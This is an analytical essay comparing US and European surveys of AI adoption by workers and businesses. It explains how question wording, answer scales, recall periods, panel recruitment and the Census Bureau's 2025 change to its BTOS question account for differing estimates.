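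If "not much" counts as use, Pew's total rises to 48%, close to Gallup's 45% in August and 46% in the autumn. Pew's "none" and "had heard nothing" groups together make up 50%, close to the 49% of employees who told Gallup that they never used AI. The two organizations seem to have found similar levels of AI use among workers but defined users differently.

Pew's own article draws that line inconsistently. It reports that 36% of workers who don't use AI think at least some of their work could be done with it. But it counts everyone who answered "not much" as a non-user, and they make up about a third of that group (27 out of 77).

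The filter question matters less. Among workers who had heard of AI at work, 23% said AI did at least some of their work. Even if the other 12% of workers used AI at the same rate, which is unlikely, asking them would add only about three points to the overall share.

### Amount and frequency

Pew's 21% is close to Gallup's figures for frequent use, which were 23% in August and 26% in the autumn. Goldschlag even describes a Gallup rise from 12% to 19% as a rise in "the same percent" as Pew's. That 19% matches Gallup's figure for frequent use in the second quarter of 2025, when its figure for any use was already 40%.

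Pew asks how much of people's work is done with AI, while Gallup asks how often they use it. Someone who uses a chatbot for ten minutes a day is a daily user, but could reasonably answer "not much" to Pew, since ten minutes is only 2% of an eight-hour day. In the November 2024 RPS, about a third of those who used generative AI every workday used it for less than an hour a day. Gallup counts such people as frequent users, but they may not be in Pew's 21%, which is the most likely reason Pew's figure is lower.

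Other workers could count in Pew's figure but not in Gallup's. A consultant who writes one long report a month, and drafts most of it with AI, could answer "some" to Pew but fall below Gallup's threshold for frequent use. So could a call-center agent whose employer's system sorts her calls and suggests replies. She may never open an AI tool herself, but Pew asks about work "done with AI" and mentions employers in the question's introduction. The two groups therefore overlap but are not the same, and their similar size is partly luck. Pew's figure was two points below Gallup's in August. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 1.7 points, allowing for weighting, so the difference is probably real. But both figures are rounded, and the gap before rounding could be little more than one point.

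### The lowest answer on the scale

The least frequent answer option in a survey question has a large effect on the share of people counted as using AI at all. Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) asked 1,309 employed people in June 2026 how much they used AI tools or applications at work. It offered "rarely" where Gallup has "a few times a year".

| Level | Ipsos, June 2026 | Gallup, August 2026 |
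|---|---|---|
| Daily or more often | 17% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 29% | 32% |
| Any use | 62% | 53% |

Given the size of the Ipsos sample, chance could explain the differences in the first two rows. The nine-point gap in the last row is too large for that. Timing doesn't explain it either, because Gallup's survey came two months later, when use should have been slightly higher. The "rarely" option in the Ipsos survey, which 23% chose, probably explains the gap. It suits people who have tried AI only once or twice and have no obvious place on Gallup's scale. Without the people who chose it, the Ipsos total would be 39%.

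Business surveys have the same difficulty defining use. In late 2025, the Census Bureau changed the BTOS question to count more activities as use, without widening the definition of AI, and this raised its figure.

### From workers to tasks

A yes-or-no question counts a worker who uses AI for one small job a week the same as one who uses it for nearly everything. Bick and colleagues asked about individual tasks in four rounds of the RPS between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker typed in their occupation, and the survey matched it to O*NET, a government database that lists each occupation's tasks and rates their importance. The survey then showed the ten most important tasks. Workers ticked the ones they performed, 4.7 on average, and those who used generative AI marked the ones it regularly helped with.

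An occupation's adoption rate is the share of its workers who use generative AI for their job at all. A task's adoption rate is the share of workers who use generative AI for that task, among those who perform it. Bick and colleagues call the pattern of adoption "widespread but shallow". The rate was at least 20% in over 80% of occupations but in only about 40% of tasks. It was above 50% in about 40% of occupations but in only 2.8% of tasks. No task exceeded 70%, while the rates for software developers and chief executives were 79% and 80%.

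An occupation's rate can be higher than the rate for any of its tasks because one task is enough for a yes. Suppose that everyone in an occupation performs five tasks and that 30% of them use AI for each. If the same 30% use it for all five, then 30% answer yes to the general question. If each choice is independent of the others, the share who use it for at least one task is

1 − (1 − 0.3)^5

or 83%. The amount of AI-assisted work is identical in the two cases, but the headline figure is nearly three times as high in the second.

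Real occupations lie between these extremes, since people who use AI for one task tend to use it for others. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. The task and the individual worker together explain 44%, while age, sex, race and education add hardly anything. A software company and a town hall might therefore report the same share of users but differ greatly in how much of their work AI assists.

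Some of the contrast between the task rates and the occupation rates comes from the method, which pushes the task rates down in two ways. The list omits tasks outside an occupation's top ten, and someone who uses a chatbot only to tidy up emails may find no task that matches. OpenAI's classification puts more than 15% of ChatGPT chats under editing written material, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that as a task, because in most jobs editing is part of something larger, such as preparing a report. The word "regularly" also excludes occasional help.

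A yes-or-no question also misses growth in use among people who already use AI. Bick and colleagues found that users who had started at least six months earlier used generative AI for 0.4 more tasks than newer users with similar jobs. Earlier adopters may be keener on AI, so experience may not be the whole cause. But if people do use AI for more tasks over time, AI's share of the work can grow while the share of workers who answer yes stays the same.

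## Who is asked: random and volunteer panels

Comparing the RPS with SHED, the Federal Reserve's household survey, comes close to an experiment on how much the choice of respondents matters. The Federal Reserve based the generative AI question in its October 2025 SHED on the one in the RPS, with the same definition and the same three examples. Of the 7,488 workers who answered, 25% had used generative AI at their job in the previous month. A month later, the RPS found that 41% used it for their job. SHED's respondents came from a random sample of addresses and the RPS's were volunteers, so the obvious conclusion is that volunteers use more AI than other people.

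The two questions differ, though. The RPS question is in the present tense and mentions no period. The questionnaire in the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) includes the question "Did you use Generative AI at your job last month?", followed by the instruction "Please do not include seeing AI results from search engines." People who say yes then choose how often they used it, from multiple times per day to less than one day per week.

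### How each survey finds its respondents

Ipsos, a research company, ran SHED between 17 and 28 October 2025 on its KnowledgePanel, a probability-based panel. Ipsos picks addresses at random, invites residents to join, and supplies a device and internet access to members who lack them.

Few people accept an invitation to join a panel. According to the Federal Reserve, 9.1% of those Ipsos contacted agreed to join, 62.4% of those completed the profile survey required for membership, and 73.2% of the members selected for SHED finished it. Multiplying the three rates gives about 4%, and Gallup's figures imply roughly the same rate for its own panel. Most respondents received $5, but Ipsos paid $15 to people in hard-to-reach groups, including adults under 30.

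Bick, Blandin and Deming buy their sample from Qualtrics, a survey company with an opt-in panel of about 15 million people recruited online. Panel members earn between $1.65 and $2.75 for completing the survey.

Qualtrics uses quotas rather than selecting people at random. It directs invitations so that the sample matches the population aged 18 to 64 on sex, age, race and ethnicity, education, marital status, number of children, household income and region. It also tries to remove careless answers, which are a risk when people answer surveys for small payments. It excludes anyone who finishes in less than half the median time of a trial run or who won't promise to give their best answers. Qualtrics staff then review the remaining responses and discard suspicious ones, which Bick and colleagues put at around 10% of the total.

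The quotas leave some gaps between the sample and the workforce. In the four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, 26.8% of the employed respondents had a high school education or less, compared with 32.1% in the Current Population Survey. Bick and colleagues close these gaps by raking, as Gallup does, but with a much longer list of targets, which has 295 categories and includes employment status and occupation.

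Weighting by occupation is valuable because AI use varies so much between jobs. In the RPS it ranges from 5% of animal caretakers to 87% of computer and information research scientists, so a sample with too many programmers would exaggerate AI use even if its mix of ages and degrees matched the population's. SHED's weights cover age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, household income, region and residence in a metropolitan area, but not occupation. They barely change the AI result. Before weighting, 24.7% of workers (1,850 of 7,488) answered the follow-up question for users.

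On paper, then, the RPS corrects for more traits than SHED does, while SHED starts from a better sample.

### From shares of users to shares of workers

In SHED's published results, 30% of workers who had used generative AI in the past month chose "daily" or "multiple times per day". Those users were only a quarter of all workers, so the figure to compare with Gallup's 12% is 7.5% of all workers (0.25 × 30%).

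The table does this for every answer and adds up the results from the top, so each running total can be compared with the nearest figure from Gallup or the RPS.

| Frequency last month (SHED) | Share of users | Share of all workers | Running total | Nearest figure elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple times per day | 15% | 3.75% | 3.75% | |
| Daily | 15% | 3.75% | 7.5% | 12% (Gallup and RPS) |
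| Several days per week | 24% | 6% | 13.5% | 26% (Gallup) |
| Weekly | 17% | 4.25% | 17.75% | 35% (RPS, at least once last week) |
| Less than one day per week | 29% | 7.25% | 25% | 41% (RPS), 46% (Gallup) |

SHED's figures are lower at every level of use, by between a third and a half. Gallup and the RPS, by contrast, agree on daily use, and neither is consistently higher for less frequent use. Differences in question wording mostly affect occasional users' answers, so a gap that extends to daily users looks more like a difference in who answered.

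Chance explains little of the difference. The Federal Reserve publishes a design effect of 1.14 for SHED, meaning that weighting raises the variance of the results to 1.14 times that of a simple random sample. The margin of error grows with the square root of the variance, so it is about 7% wider. That makes the margin about one point on the 25% and about 0.6 points on the 7.5%.

### Dates, recall and the mix of workers

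Bick and colleagues report that AI use in the RPS rose from 37.4% in August 2025 to 40.7% in November, about one point a month. The two surveys compared here were about a month apart, so growth explains about one point of the 16-point gap. It might explain two if people interviewed in late October took "last month" to mean September.

The recall periods make the gap harder to explain, because the RPS found more use in a single week (35%) than SHED found in a month. We estimate from SHED's frequency data that it would have found about 20% of workers using generative AI in a single week, 15 points below the RPS. This estimate counts nearly everyone who used it at least weekly and perhaps a third of those who used it less than one day a week.

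Unlike the RPS, SHED includes workers over 64. In SHED, 13% of workers aged 60 and over had used generative AI. If people over 64 are 7% of workers and use it at that rate, excluding them raises SHED's overall rate from 25% to 26%. Even if they were a tenth of workers and none of them used it, the rate for everyone else would be only 28%.

SHED also counts anyone who did any paid work in the previous month, including retirees with an occasional job. It found that 27% of adults were retired and 16% of retirees had done some paid work, so working retirees were about 4% of all adults. Since 60% of adults had worked, they were about 7% of workers. Many of them are also among the workers over 64, so counting them does not explain a further point or two of the difference between surveys.

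No age group in SHED comes near the RPS average of 41%. The highest rate is 31%, among workers aged 30 to 44. Among education groups, only workers with a graduate degree are above the RPS average, at 43%, while those with a bachelor's degree are at 34%. SHED's rates would produce the RPS average only in a sample made up almost entirely of people with graduate degrees.

The actual difference in education is much smaller. Before weighting, 45.7% of the RPS's employed respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 42.6% in the Current Population Survey. Applying SHED's rates to each mix of education levels gives totals about one point apart, and the RPS's weights remove even that gap.

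SHED's results look oddest for young workers, whose use of AI was well below what the RPS had found a year earlier. In late 2025, SHED found that 20% of workers under 30 had used generative AI at work, compared with 31% of those aged 30 to 44. The gap was much smaller in the 2024 rounds of the RPS, at 29% for workers aged 18 to 29 and 31% for those in their thirties, according to the working-paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* by Bick and colleagues.

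One of the surveys probably has an unrepresentative sample of young adults, but it isn't clear which. Young adults who sign up to answer surveys online may be keener on technology than their peers. But Ipsos had to offer under-30s three times the usual payment, and those who accept may not be typical either. If under-30s are about a quarter of workers, raising their rate to 31% would add less than three points to SHED's total.

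### Search results, and "at" or "for" a job

SHED's instruction to leave out search results could exclude frequent users as well as occasional ones. A purchasing clerk who looks up suppliers all day and reads the AI summary above the results each time uses AI-written text more often than many chatbot users. Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* describes a Pew study in which people who saw such a summary clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when there was no summary. For some searches, people seem to get their answer from the summary alone.

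The RPS has no such instruction. One of the three examples in its definition is Gemini, Google's AI, which the clerk may well connect with a Google search.

We can roughly check how many people this affects against Gottfried and colleagues' finding that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work in February 2026. Their question was about chatbots, so people who only read search summaries had little reason to say yes. If such people made up most of the gap between the RPS and SHED, the chatbot question should have produced a figure close to SHED's 25%. Instead, the figure was only five points below the RPS's 43% for the same quarter. The instruction may well explain a few points of the gap, but it can't explain 16.

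The question wording also differs slightly, with the RPS asking about use "for your job" and SHED about use "at your job". A teacher who writes a worksheet with a chatbot at home on Sunday has used it for her job, but she might not count that as using it at her job. The same goes for someone who uses a chatbot on a personal phone because their employer's computers block it. Nobody has measured how much the wording matters, but it should matter less for the 39% of SHED's workers who had worked at least partly from home in the previous week.

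One SHED result suggests that its question missed some people with experience of generative AI. After the questions on use, the Federal Reserve asked all workers whether they agreed that generative AI saves time. It found that 81% of users and 44% of all workers agreed. Users who agreed were therefore about 20% of all workers. The other 24% of all workers agreed but had not reported any use, and they make up about a third of non-users.

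Some of them were surely guessing, since the questionnaire invited non-users to give their view of the technology for jobs like theirs. Others may have used it at work before the previous month, or only through a search engine. If a third of these people had used generative AI for their job at some point, that third would be 8% of workers, or half the gap with the RPS.

### Whether volunteers are keener on technology

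Bick and colleagues themselves acknowledge that people who join opt-in panels may be more at ease with computers, and so more likely to use AI. The Federal Reserve notes a similar problem with SHED, since people who complete an online survey may be more comfortable with the internet than adults in general, even when the pollster has found them at random and supplied the equipment. This bias would raise both surveys' results, so it can explain a gap between them only to the extent that it is stronger among volunteers.

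Leaving out people without internet access is a minor problem, because 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access in 2022. If the other 3.2% were all workers who never used AI, including them would lower the RPS's figure from 41% to just under 40%.

The volunteers show one sign of leaning toward technology. Compared with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the most over-represented field of study among respondents with degrees is computing, mathematics and statistics. Weighting makes the match closer but not exact. Suppose that after weighting, these respondents' share of all graduates were still five percentage points too high, and their rate of AI use were 40 points above that of other graduates. The survey would then overstate AI use by two points among graduates and about one point among all workers.

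Careless volunteers could raise the figure in another way, by clicking "yes" without reading. To lift a true rate of 25% to 41%, a share x of the sample would have to say yes regardless, where

25 × (1 − x) + 100 × x = 41

This gives x = 16/75, or about 21%. If these people instead answered at random, saying yes half the time, they would have to make up 64% of the sample.

Neither is believable after the quality checks, and the RPS results rule out the first. If a fifth of respondents always said yes, the rate would be about 20% or more in every occupation, but it was 14% among janitors, 11% among fast food workers and 8% among receptionists.

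Bick and colleagues defend their sample largely by comparing it with other surveys. The RPS comes close to government surveys on employment, hours, earnings, industry, time with the same employer and work from home, none of which Qualtrics used as quotas. This is good evidence that the volunteers have typical working lives, but weaker evidence that their AI use is typical, because two people with the same job, hours and pay can feel very differently about chatbots.

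In the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, 27.1% of workers used generative AI for their job in December 2024, compared with 26.5% in the RPS. A YouGov survey found that 18% of American adults used ChatGPT at least weekly in April 2024, and the RPS found later that year that 19% had used it in the previous week. These matches show that the result doesn't depend on Qualtrics in particular. But the comparison surveys also used online panels run by commercial companies, so if people on such panels are more enthusiastic about AI than other people, that would raise all the estimates.

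A better test is to compare the RPS with a survey by Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses and interviews some people by telephone. In February 2024, 27% of adults aged 18 to 64 told Pew that they had ever used ChatGPT. The RPS figure for August and November 2024 was 29%.

Two later numbers complicate this apparent near-perfect agreement. Bick and colleagues later corrected for the order of their questions, which raised their share using ChatGPT to 32%. Pew's figure also rose, and by February and March 2025, 34% of all adults had used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*. That figure includes people over 64, who use chatbots much less, so the share for ages 18 to 64 must have been higher.

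A straight line between Pew's figures of 27% and 34% gives 31% for the autumn of 2024, and the true figure for working-age adults was probably higher. The corrected RPS figure of 32% fits this well, but it should be somewhat lower than Pew's, because Pew counted anyone who had ever tried ChatGPT, while the RPS showed its list of products only to people who said they used generative AI. The RPS sample may therefore lean toward people who are keener on AI, though only by a few points.

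The February 2026 result on chatbot use at work supports the same conclusion. Pew's older workers, and people who use generative AI but not chatbots, explain part of the five-point gap between Pew and the RPS. The remaining gap, perhaps three points, could be due to volunteers' enthusiasm.

### Why Gallup finds more use than SHED

Gallup's panel is also probability-based, but its results agree with the RPS on daily use and are far above SHED's. If random recruitment explained SHED's low figures, Gallup's should be low too.

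Pew's result, which comes from a random panel, also agrees with the others. The RPS figure rose by less than three percentage points between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026. Subtracting three points from Pew's 38% gives about 35% for when SHED was conducted. Some of those people might not have used a chatbot in the previous month. In the RPS, 5.5% of workers used generative AI for their job but had not done so in the previous week, and subtracting all of them from the 35% still leaves about 30%.

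Gallup covers people who work for organizations, whereas 12% of SHED's workers were self-employed and 4% had some other arrangement. If nobody in those two groups used generative AI, the rate among employees would be about 29%, still far below Gallup's 46%. Their real effect must be much smaller. SHED found that 30% of employees who usually decide how to do their tasks had used generative AI, compared with 20% of other employees. Since 55% of employees have that freedom, the rate for all employees works out as

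0.55 × 30 + 0.45 × 20 = 25.5

or practically the same as for all workers. Self-employment can't explain the difference between SHED and the RPS in any case, because the RPS follows the Current Population Survey, which counts self-employed people as employed.

The form of the question is a more likely explanation. SHED first asked a yes-or-no question about use, then asked those who said yes how often. A yes-or-no question can miss occasional users whom Gallup's scale picks up. Some people may also have said no to avoid further questions, but a no skipped only the question about frequency, so it would have saved them little effort.

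The form of the question is not the main reason for the difference, because SHED would then be short of occasional users, and it has nearly as many as Gallup. In SHED, 11.5% of workers used generative AI weekly or less often. In Gallup, 20% of employees use AI less often than "a few times a week", but many of them use it only a few times a year and would not have used it in a given month. Under the same assumptions used to estimate Gallup's last-week figure, these occasional users who had used AI in the past month would make up about 13% of employees, close to SHED's 11.5%.

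Almost all of the shortfall is among frequent users, who are 26% of employees in Gallup's survey and 13.5% of workers in SHED. The answer options may explain some of this gap. SHED has an option for weekly use and Gallup doesn't, so a few weekly users may have chosen a more frequent option in Gallup's survey. If all weekly users had done so, the comparable SHED figure would be about 18%, still eight points below Gallup's.

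Those eight points are hard to attribute to memory or modesty. Gallup's broader term, "AI", explains some of them, and the search instruction probably explains others. Both could apply to daily users, which helps explain why even SHED's daily figure is low.

The setting of the survey may have contributed too. SHED's welcome page says the survey is meant to "learn more about your financial well-being". Before the AI question, workers answered others about their money worries, childcare and hours. This is a guess, but someone in that frame of mind may think of AI as a tool they pay for or their employer provides, and forget the chatbot open in another browser tab. The setting also has an advantage, since hardly anyone would agree to take a survey about household finances because they were excited about AI.

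A fairly cheap experiment could separate these explanations. Ipsos could put the RPS question to half of its random panel and SHED's question to the other half, and Qualtrics could do the same with its volunteers. The existing evidence suggests that the two questions would produce quite different results within each panel, and that switching panels would change the result by a few points. If so, the RPS's 41% is probably a little high for workers as a whole, but SHED's 25% is further from the other random samples' results.

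## How one change of wording raised the Census Bureau's business figure

One difficulty with surveying businesses rather than workers is that one person has to answer for everyone at the business. In the Census Bureau's BTOS, the largest US survey of businesses, the share reporting AI use rose from about 10% in early autumn 2025 to 17% in November. Nearly all of the increase came from replacing four words in one question.

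### How the BTOS works

The BTOS covers most US businesses with employees, apart from farms and a few other groups such as religious organizations. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business receives the survey every twelve weeks for a year.

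The survey is voluntary and takes about nine minutes. Most questions are about business conditions in the previous two weeks, such as revenue, prices and staff numbers. The Bureau doesn't specify who should answer, so the respondent may be the owner, a bookkeeper or an office manager.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the survey's response rate at around 10% for the winter of 2025–26, when businesses in the six panels sent in about 117,000 responses. A single round brings in about 20,000, so a result of 17% has a margin of error of roughly half a percentage point by the formula for a simple random sample.

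Nine in ten businesses don't reply to the survey, which is a bigger worry than sampling error. The Bureau weights the answers only by state, industry and size of business. After the first round it contacts businesses only by email, so those that do little of their work online may reply less often, which would push the AI figure up. But this bias would have been much the same before and after the wording changed, so it can't explain the jump.

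Respondents can also answer "do not know", and Allen reports that 10% to 11% of them did so in the last four rounds of 2025. The Bureau includes these businesses in the total when it calculates percentages, so of every 100 that answered, about 18 said yes, 10 or 11 didn't know and 71 or 72 said no. Leaving out those that didn't know would raise the yes rate to about 20%.

### From "goods or services" to "any of its business functions"

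From September 2023, the BTOS asked businesses, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" The question covered the most recent two-week period and gave machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples of AI. On 17 November 2025, the Bureau replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), that winter's questionnaire, kept the same two-week period and examples.

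For example, a bakery owner might use a chatbot to write her newsletter and an AI feature in her accounting software to sort receipts. Because she doesn't use AI to make the bread, her correct answer to the old question was no, but the new wording makes it yes even though her use of AI hasn't changed.

The first result under the new wording was 17.3%, up from 10% under the old wording. Some of that rise was real growth, because the first new round began eight weeks after the last old one. A federal government shutdown had stopped data collection from 6 October to 16 November. The old measure had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, according to Allen. At that pace, eight weeks would add about 0.6 points, so the change of wording would account for more than six points of the rise.

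On the same day, the Bureau also added a long set of questions about AI. The opening page told businesses to expect them, which may have attracted those with something to report. But the extra questions ended in February 2026, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* puts overall use between 17% and 20% from December to May. If the longer form had caused much of the jump, the rate should have fallen when the form became shorter.

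The effect of the wording varied by industry. Among the five large industries that Allen compares, manufacturing had the largest proportional increase, at 159%, and professional services had the smallest, at 47%. But professional services rose more in percentage points, by 10.6 compared with 7.5 for manufacturing. Calculated from these figures, the rate went from about 4.7% to 12.2% in manufacturing and from about 22.6% to 33.2% in professional services.

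The old question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. That included a lawyer drafting a contract with AI, because a law firm sells documents and advice. A furniture factory is more likely to use AI for its advertising or accounts, which the old question left out. Law firms and consultancies have marketing and accounts departments too, so the new wording also added many users there. Even so, more than six in ten businesses in the information sector, where use was highest, did not use AI for any function, according to EIG (the Economic Innovation Group).

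### Why the Bureau changed the question, and what it lost

The Bureau had interviewed businesses about how they understood the old question. According to the passages quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, some people said they "did not see their business as a producer of goods or services" and decided the question didn't apply to them. Others said no at first, then mentioned using AI for hiring, project management or accounting, or through features built into their software.

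People in the first group may have misunderstood the old question, since a business that sells cleaning or tax advice does produce a service. The old figure was therefore probably too low even as a measure of AI use in production. People in the second group mostly answered the old question correctly, and the Bureau has now widened it to include them. The rise to 17% probably reflects both a more accurate count of AI use in production and the broader question.

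Accounts of the old wording's purpose differ somewhat. The U.S. Census Bureau contrasts producing goods or services with "simple tasks like drafting emails", and Allen says the cautious wording was meant to capture significant use. If so, leaving out the bakery's newsletter was deliberate. But Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) write in *Mind the Gap* that when the Bureau announced the change, it suggested that it had wanted a broader measure all along. They think the narrow reading fits the Bureau's own tests better.

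Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the new question because the Bureau would have to start again and could no longer track growth from 2023 onward. Kharazian supports the change, arguing that much American work takes place in back offices, where AI is already changing tasks. Ramp, which sells payment cards and spending software to businesses, has an interest in the argument because it publishes a rival index that put business AI adoption at 46.6% in December 2025.

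The objection is right about the series break. The difference between 10% and 17% doesn't measure growth, and multiplying the old figures by 1.7 doesn't make them comparable with the new ones. The multiplier varies by industry, from about 1.5 for professional services to 2.6 for manufacturing, so the national one would shift as some industries took up AI faster than others. But Kharazian goes too far when he says that the change makes the earlier data essentially worthless. The old results can still be compared with each other, and they show two years of growth under one definition.

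Asking both versions of the question for a few rounds would have avoided most of the loss. If half of each panel had kept the old wording, each half would have supplied about 10,000 answers a round, enough to measure the effect of the wording to within about a percentage point. The RPS had done much the same in August 2025 when it changed the order of its questions.

The Bureau has since changed the question again. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Since 19 October, the Bureau has asked businesses in the BTOS whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with the old name in brackets, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

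Willison wonders whether the new name will affect the results. The new examples could matter as much. The old examples were technologies, such as machine learning, while the new ones are uses, such as marketing, coding, customer service and pricing. An owner who doesn't know what natural language processing is may well recognize AI-written marketing, which would raise the figure. The new name could lower the figure if people think it sounds too grand for a chatbot.

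### What European businesses report

Before November 2025, the BTOS didn't measure how many businesses used AI for any purpose, so Bick and colleagues estimated that figure from a European survey that measures both kinds of use.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinated that survey, which went to 157,000 firms in early 2025. Firms mark which AI technologies they use on a list of eight, including speech recognition, image recognition and software that generates text or code. Those that choose at least one count as users and then say which parts of the business AI helps with. The options include "production or service processes".

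In early 2025, 20% of firms in the EU used at least one of the AI technologies, but only 4% used AI for production. Averaged across countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose was five times the share using it for production. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a summary by the same economists, reports that 35% of the firms that used AI used it for marketing and sales, the most common purpose, and 31% for organizing business processes. About 21% used it for production.

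The two measures are also strongly correlated across countries (0.86), and Bick and colleagues used this relationship to estimate a figure for the United States. The BTOS found that 7% of businesses used AI for producing goods or services in the first quarter of 2025. In a European country with that rate, about 34% of businesses would be expected to use AI for any purpose. Multiplying 7% by five gives a similar figure, 35%.

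The estimate assumes that American businesses understood "producing goods or services" the same way European businesses understood "production or service processes". There is some doubt about that because the European questionnaire gave examples such as predictive maintenance, tools for classifying products or finding defects, drones that monitor production, and assembly robots. A translation agency in Lyon that runs every text through AI might not think those examples covered its work, while a similar agency in Chicago, which saw no such examples, could easily have said yes to the American question.

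If European firms read the production question more narrowly than American firms did, fewer of them would have said yes, and the ratio of five would be too high for the United States. The American ratio does look much lower. When the Bureau changed its wording, its figure rose from 10% to 17.3%, a factor of 1.7.

### Why the new question finds half as much

The new question's 17% is half of the projected 34%, and even this comparison favors the projection, because the projection is for early 2025 and the result is from November. The old question's figure had reached about 10% by October, and from that the St. Louis Fed projects a rate of 45.4% for AI use for any purpose. This second projection is less reliable because it goes beyond the range of the European survey, where the highest rate of AI use in production was Sweden's 9%.

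Firm size explains more of the gap than Bick and colleagues suggest. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, while the BTOS includes them. When Bick and colleagues removed these firms from the American data, the projection fell from 34% to 30% and the November result rose from 17.3% to 19.4%. They describe the adjustments as modest, but together the two changes narrow the gap by more than a third, from 16.7 points to 10.6.

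The surveys also differ in that the BTOS asks one general question, while the European survey lists technologies, which can help respondents remember what they use. In an earlier set of extra questions, from December 2023 to February 2024, the Bureau showed businesses a list of 18 AI technologies and asked which they had used in producing goods or services. This put AI use at 8.8%, compared with 5.0% for the ordinary question at the time. If a list had the same effect on the new question, the figure for firms with at least ten employees would rise from 17.3% to about 30%.

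The list may not account for all of that, since it came with a recall period of six months instead of two weeks. The European survey asks about the firm's current use, with no fixed period. An accountant whose firm uses AI only to check tax returns every spring could say in November that the firm uses AI, but not that it did so in the last two weeks.

The result could also depend on who answers. Eurostat asks for someone with major responsibility for technology, or the managing director or owner in a smaller firm, whereas the BTOS accepts anyone. But "do not know" answers can explain only part of the difference. Even if every business that gave that answer had been using AI, the November figure would have been about 28%, still below 34%. This calculation leaves out people who wrongly answered no, because the survey can't detect them.

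Allen suggests that businesses may also still assume, out of habit, that the BTOS is asking about substantial use. Many of those that answered in November 2025 had seen the old question in the summer, and some may not have noticed the change.

### Was the gap between workers and businesses an illusion?

For two years, economists had puzzled over why 35% to 40% of American workers said they used AI when only 5% to 7% of businesses did. The St. Louis Fed's summary calls this disconnect "mostly illusory", though some had taken the low business figure as a sign that companies were slow to adopt AI and that their employees had started using it first.

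The conclusion is sound for the old business figures. They measured only the use of AI in production, whereas the RPS measures its use for any part of a job.

The American evidence makes "mostly" harder to defend. In November 2025 the RPS found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their job. The old BTOS question would probably have given a little under 11% that month, about 30 points lower, and the new one gave 17%, about 23 points lower. The change of wording therefore removed less than a quarter of the gap. For most of the gap to disappear, the true rate for American businesses would have to be close to the European projection, and no BTOS result for businesses as a whole has been that high.

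The European data support the claim better. In the countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, the share of workers using AI was on average only four percentage points above the share of firms using it. Countries where a larger share of workers use AI also tend to have a larger share of firms that report using it. The correlation is 0.99 across the five EU countries in Bick and colleagues' worker survey and 0.73 across 33 countries in Eurostat's surveys.

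But similar percentages don't prove that workers and firms are reporting the same use. A firm of 200 people counts as a user even if only its marketing team uses AI, and a factory with autonomous robots counts even if nobody there has ever used a chatbot. Some of the remaining American gap also comes from counting each business once, whatever its size. When Bonney and colleagues weighted businesses by employment, the BTOS rate for the winter of 2025–26 rose from 18% to 32%.

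### Workers who use AI where the business does not

The new wording was accompanied by extra questions, the BTOS's second AI supplement, which ran from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau added questions about employees' own use of AI because of outside interest, according to its request for approval of the questionnaire, *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025). The Bureau tested the questions in two rounds of interviews and expected the whole form to take 20 minutes.

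Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of businesses used AI in a business function, but that workers used it for their tasks in 23% of businesses. The survey had about 117,000 responses, so chance can't explain the five-point difference.

The difference comes from the wording of the questions and their examples. The standing question asks whether "this business" used AI in the last two weeks, and its examples are technical. A later question asks whether the business's employees used AI in the last six months to assist with any work-related task, and its examples include writing emails and summarizing documents. The 18% appears to come from the standing question, since Bonney and colleagues pair it with the share of businesses that expect to use AI within six months (22%), which comes from the survey's other standing question on AI.

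A hypothetical roofing company with eight employees has never bought an AI product, but its office manager pastes her quotes into a free chatbot to improve the wording. The owner says no when asked whether the business used AI in any of its functions, because he thinks of machine learning and virtual agents. A few minutes later, he is asked whether employees used AI for things like writing emails, and he remembers the quotes and says yes. His answers may also differ because the office manager used the chatbot in October but not in the last two weeks.

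The questionnaire allows for such cases. It lists 15 business functions, from finance to distribution, between the two questions, and a business that has used AI in none of them skips to the question about employees.

Some businesses also use AI when none of their workers do. A hotel, for example, might have an AI agent on its website that answers guests' questions. Such businesses are among the 18% but not the 23%, so the share of businesses where only workers use AI must be larger than the five-point difference. If 3% of businesses were like the hotel, 15% would have both kinds of use and 8% would have worker use only. Even if no businesses were like the hotel, at least a fifth of those where workers use AI (5 out of 23) would not count as AI users themselves.

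Workers' uses of AI are consistent with the roofing company example. Writing and editing were the most common uses of generative AI, reported by 85% of the businesses whose workers used it, followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analyzing documents (47%). The Bureau also chose a writing task, drafting emails, as its example of something too simple for the old question.

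Even among businesses that had adopted AI, 57% used it in no more than three functions. Of these adopters, 52% used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development, and 41% for information technology. Two-thirds used AI only to help employees with tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones. Only 2% of businesses said AI had reduced their headcount.

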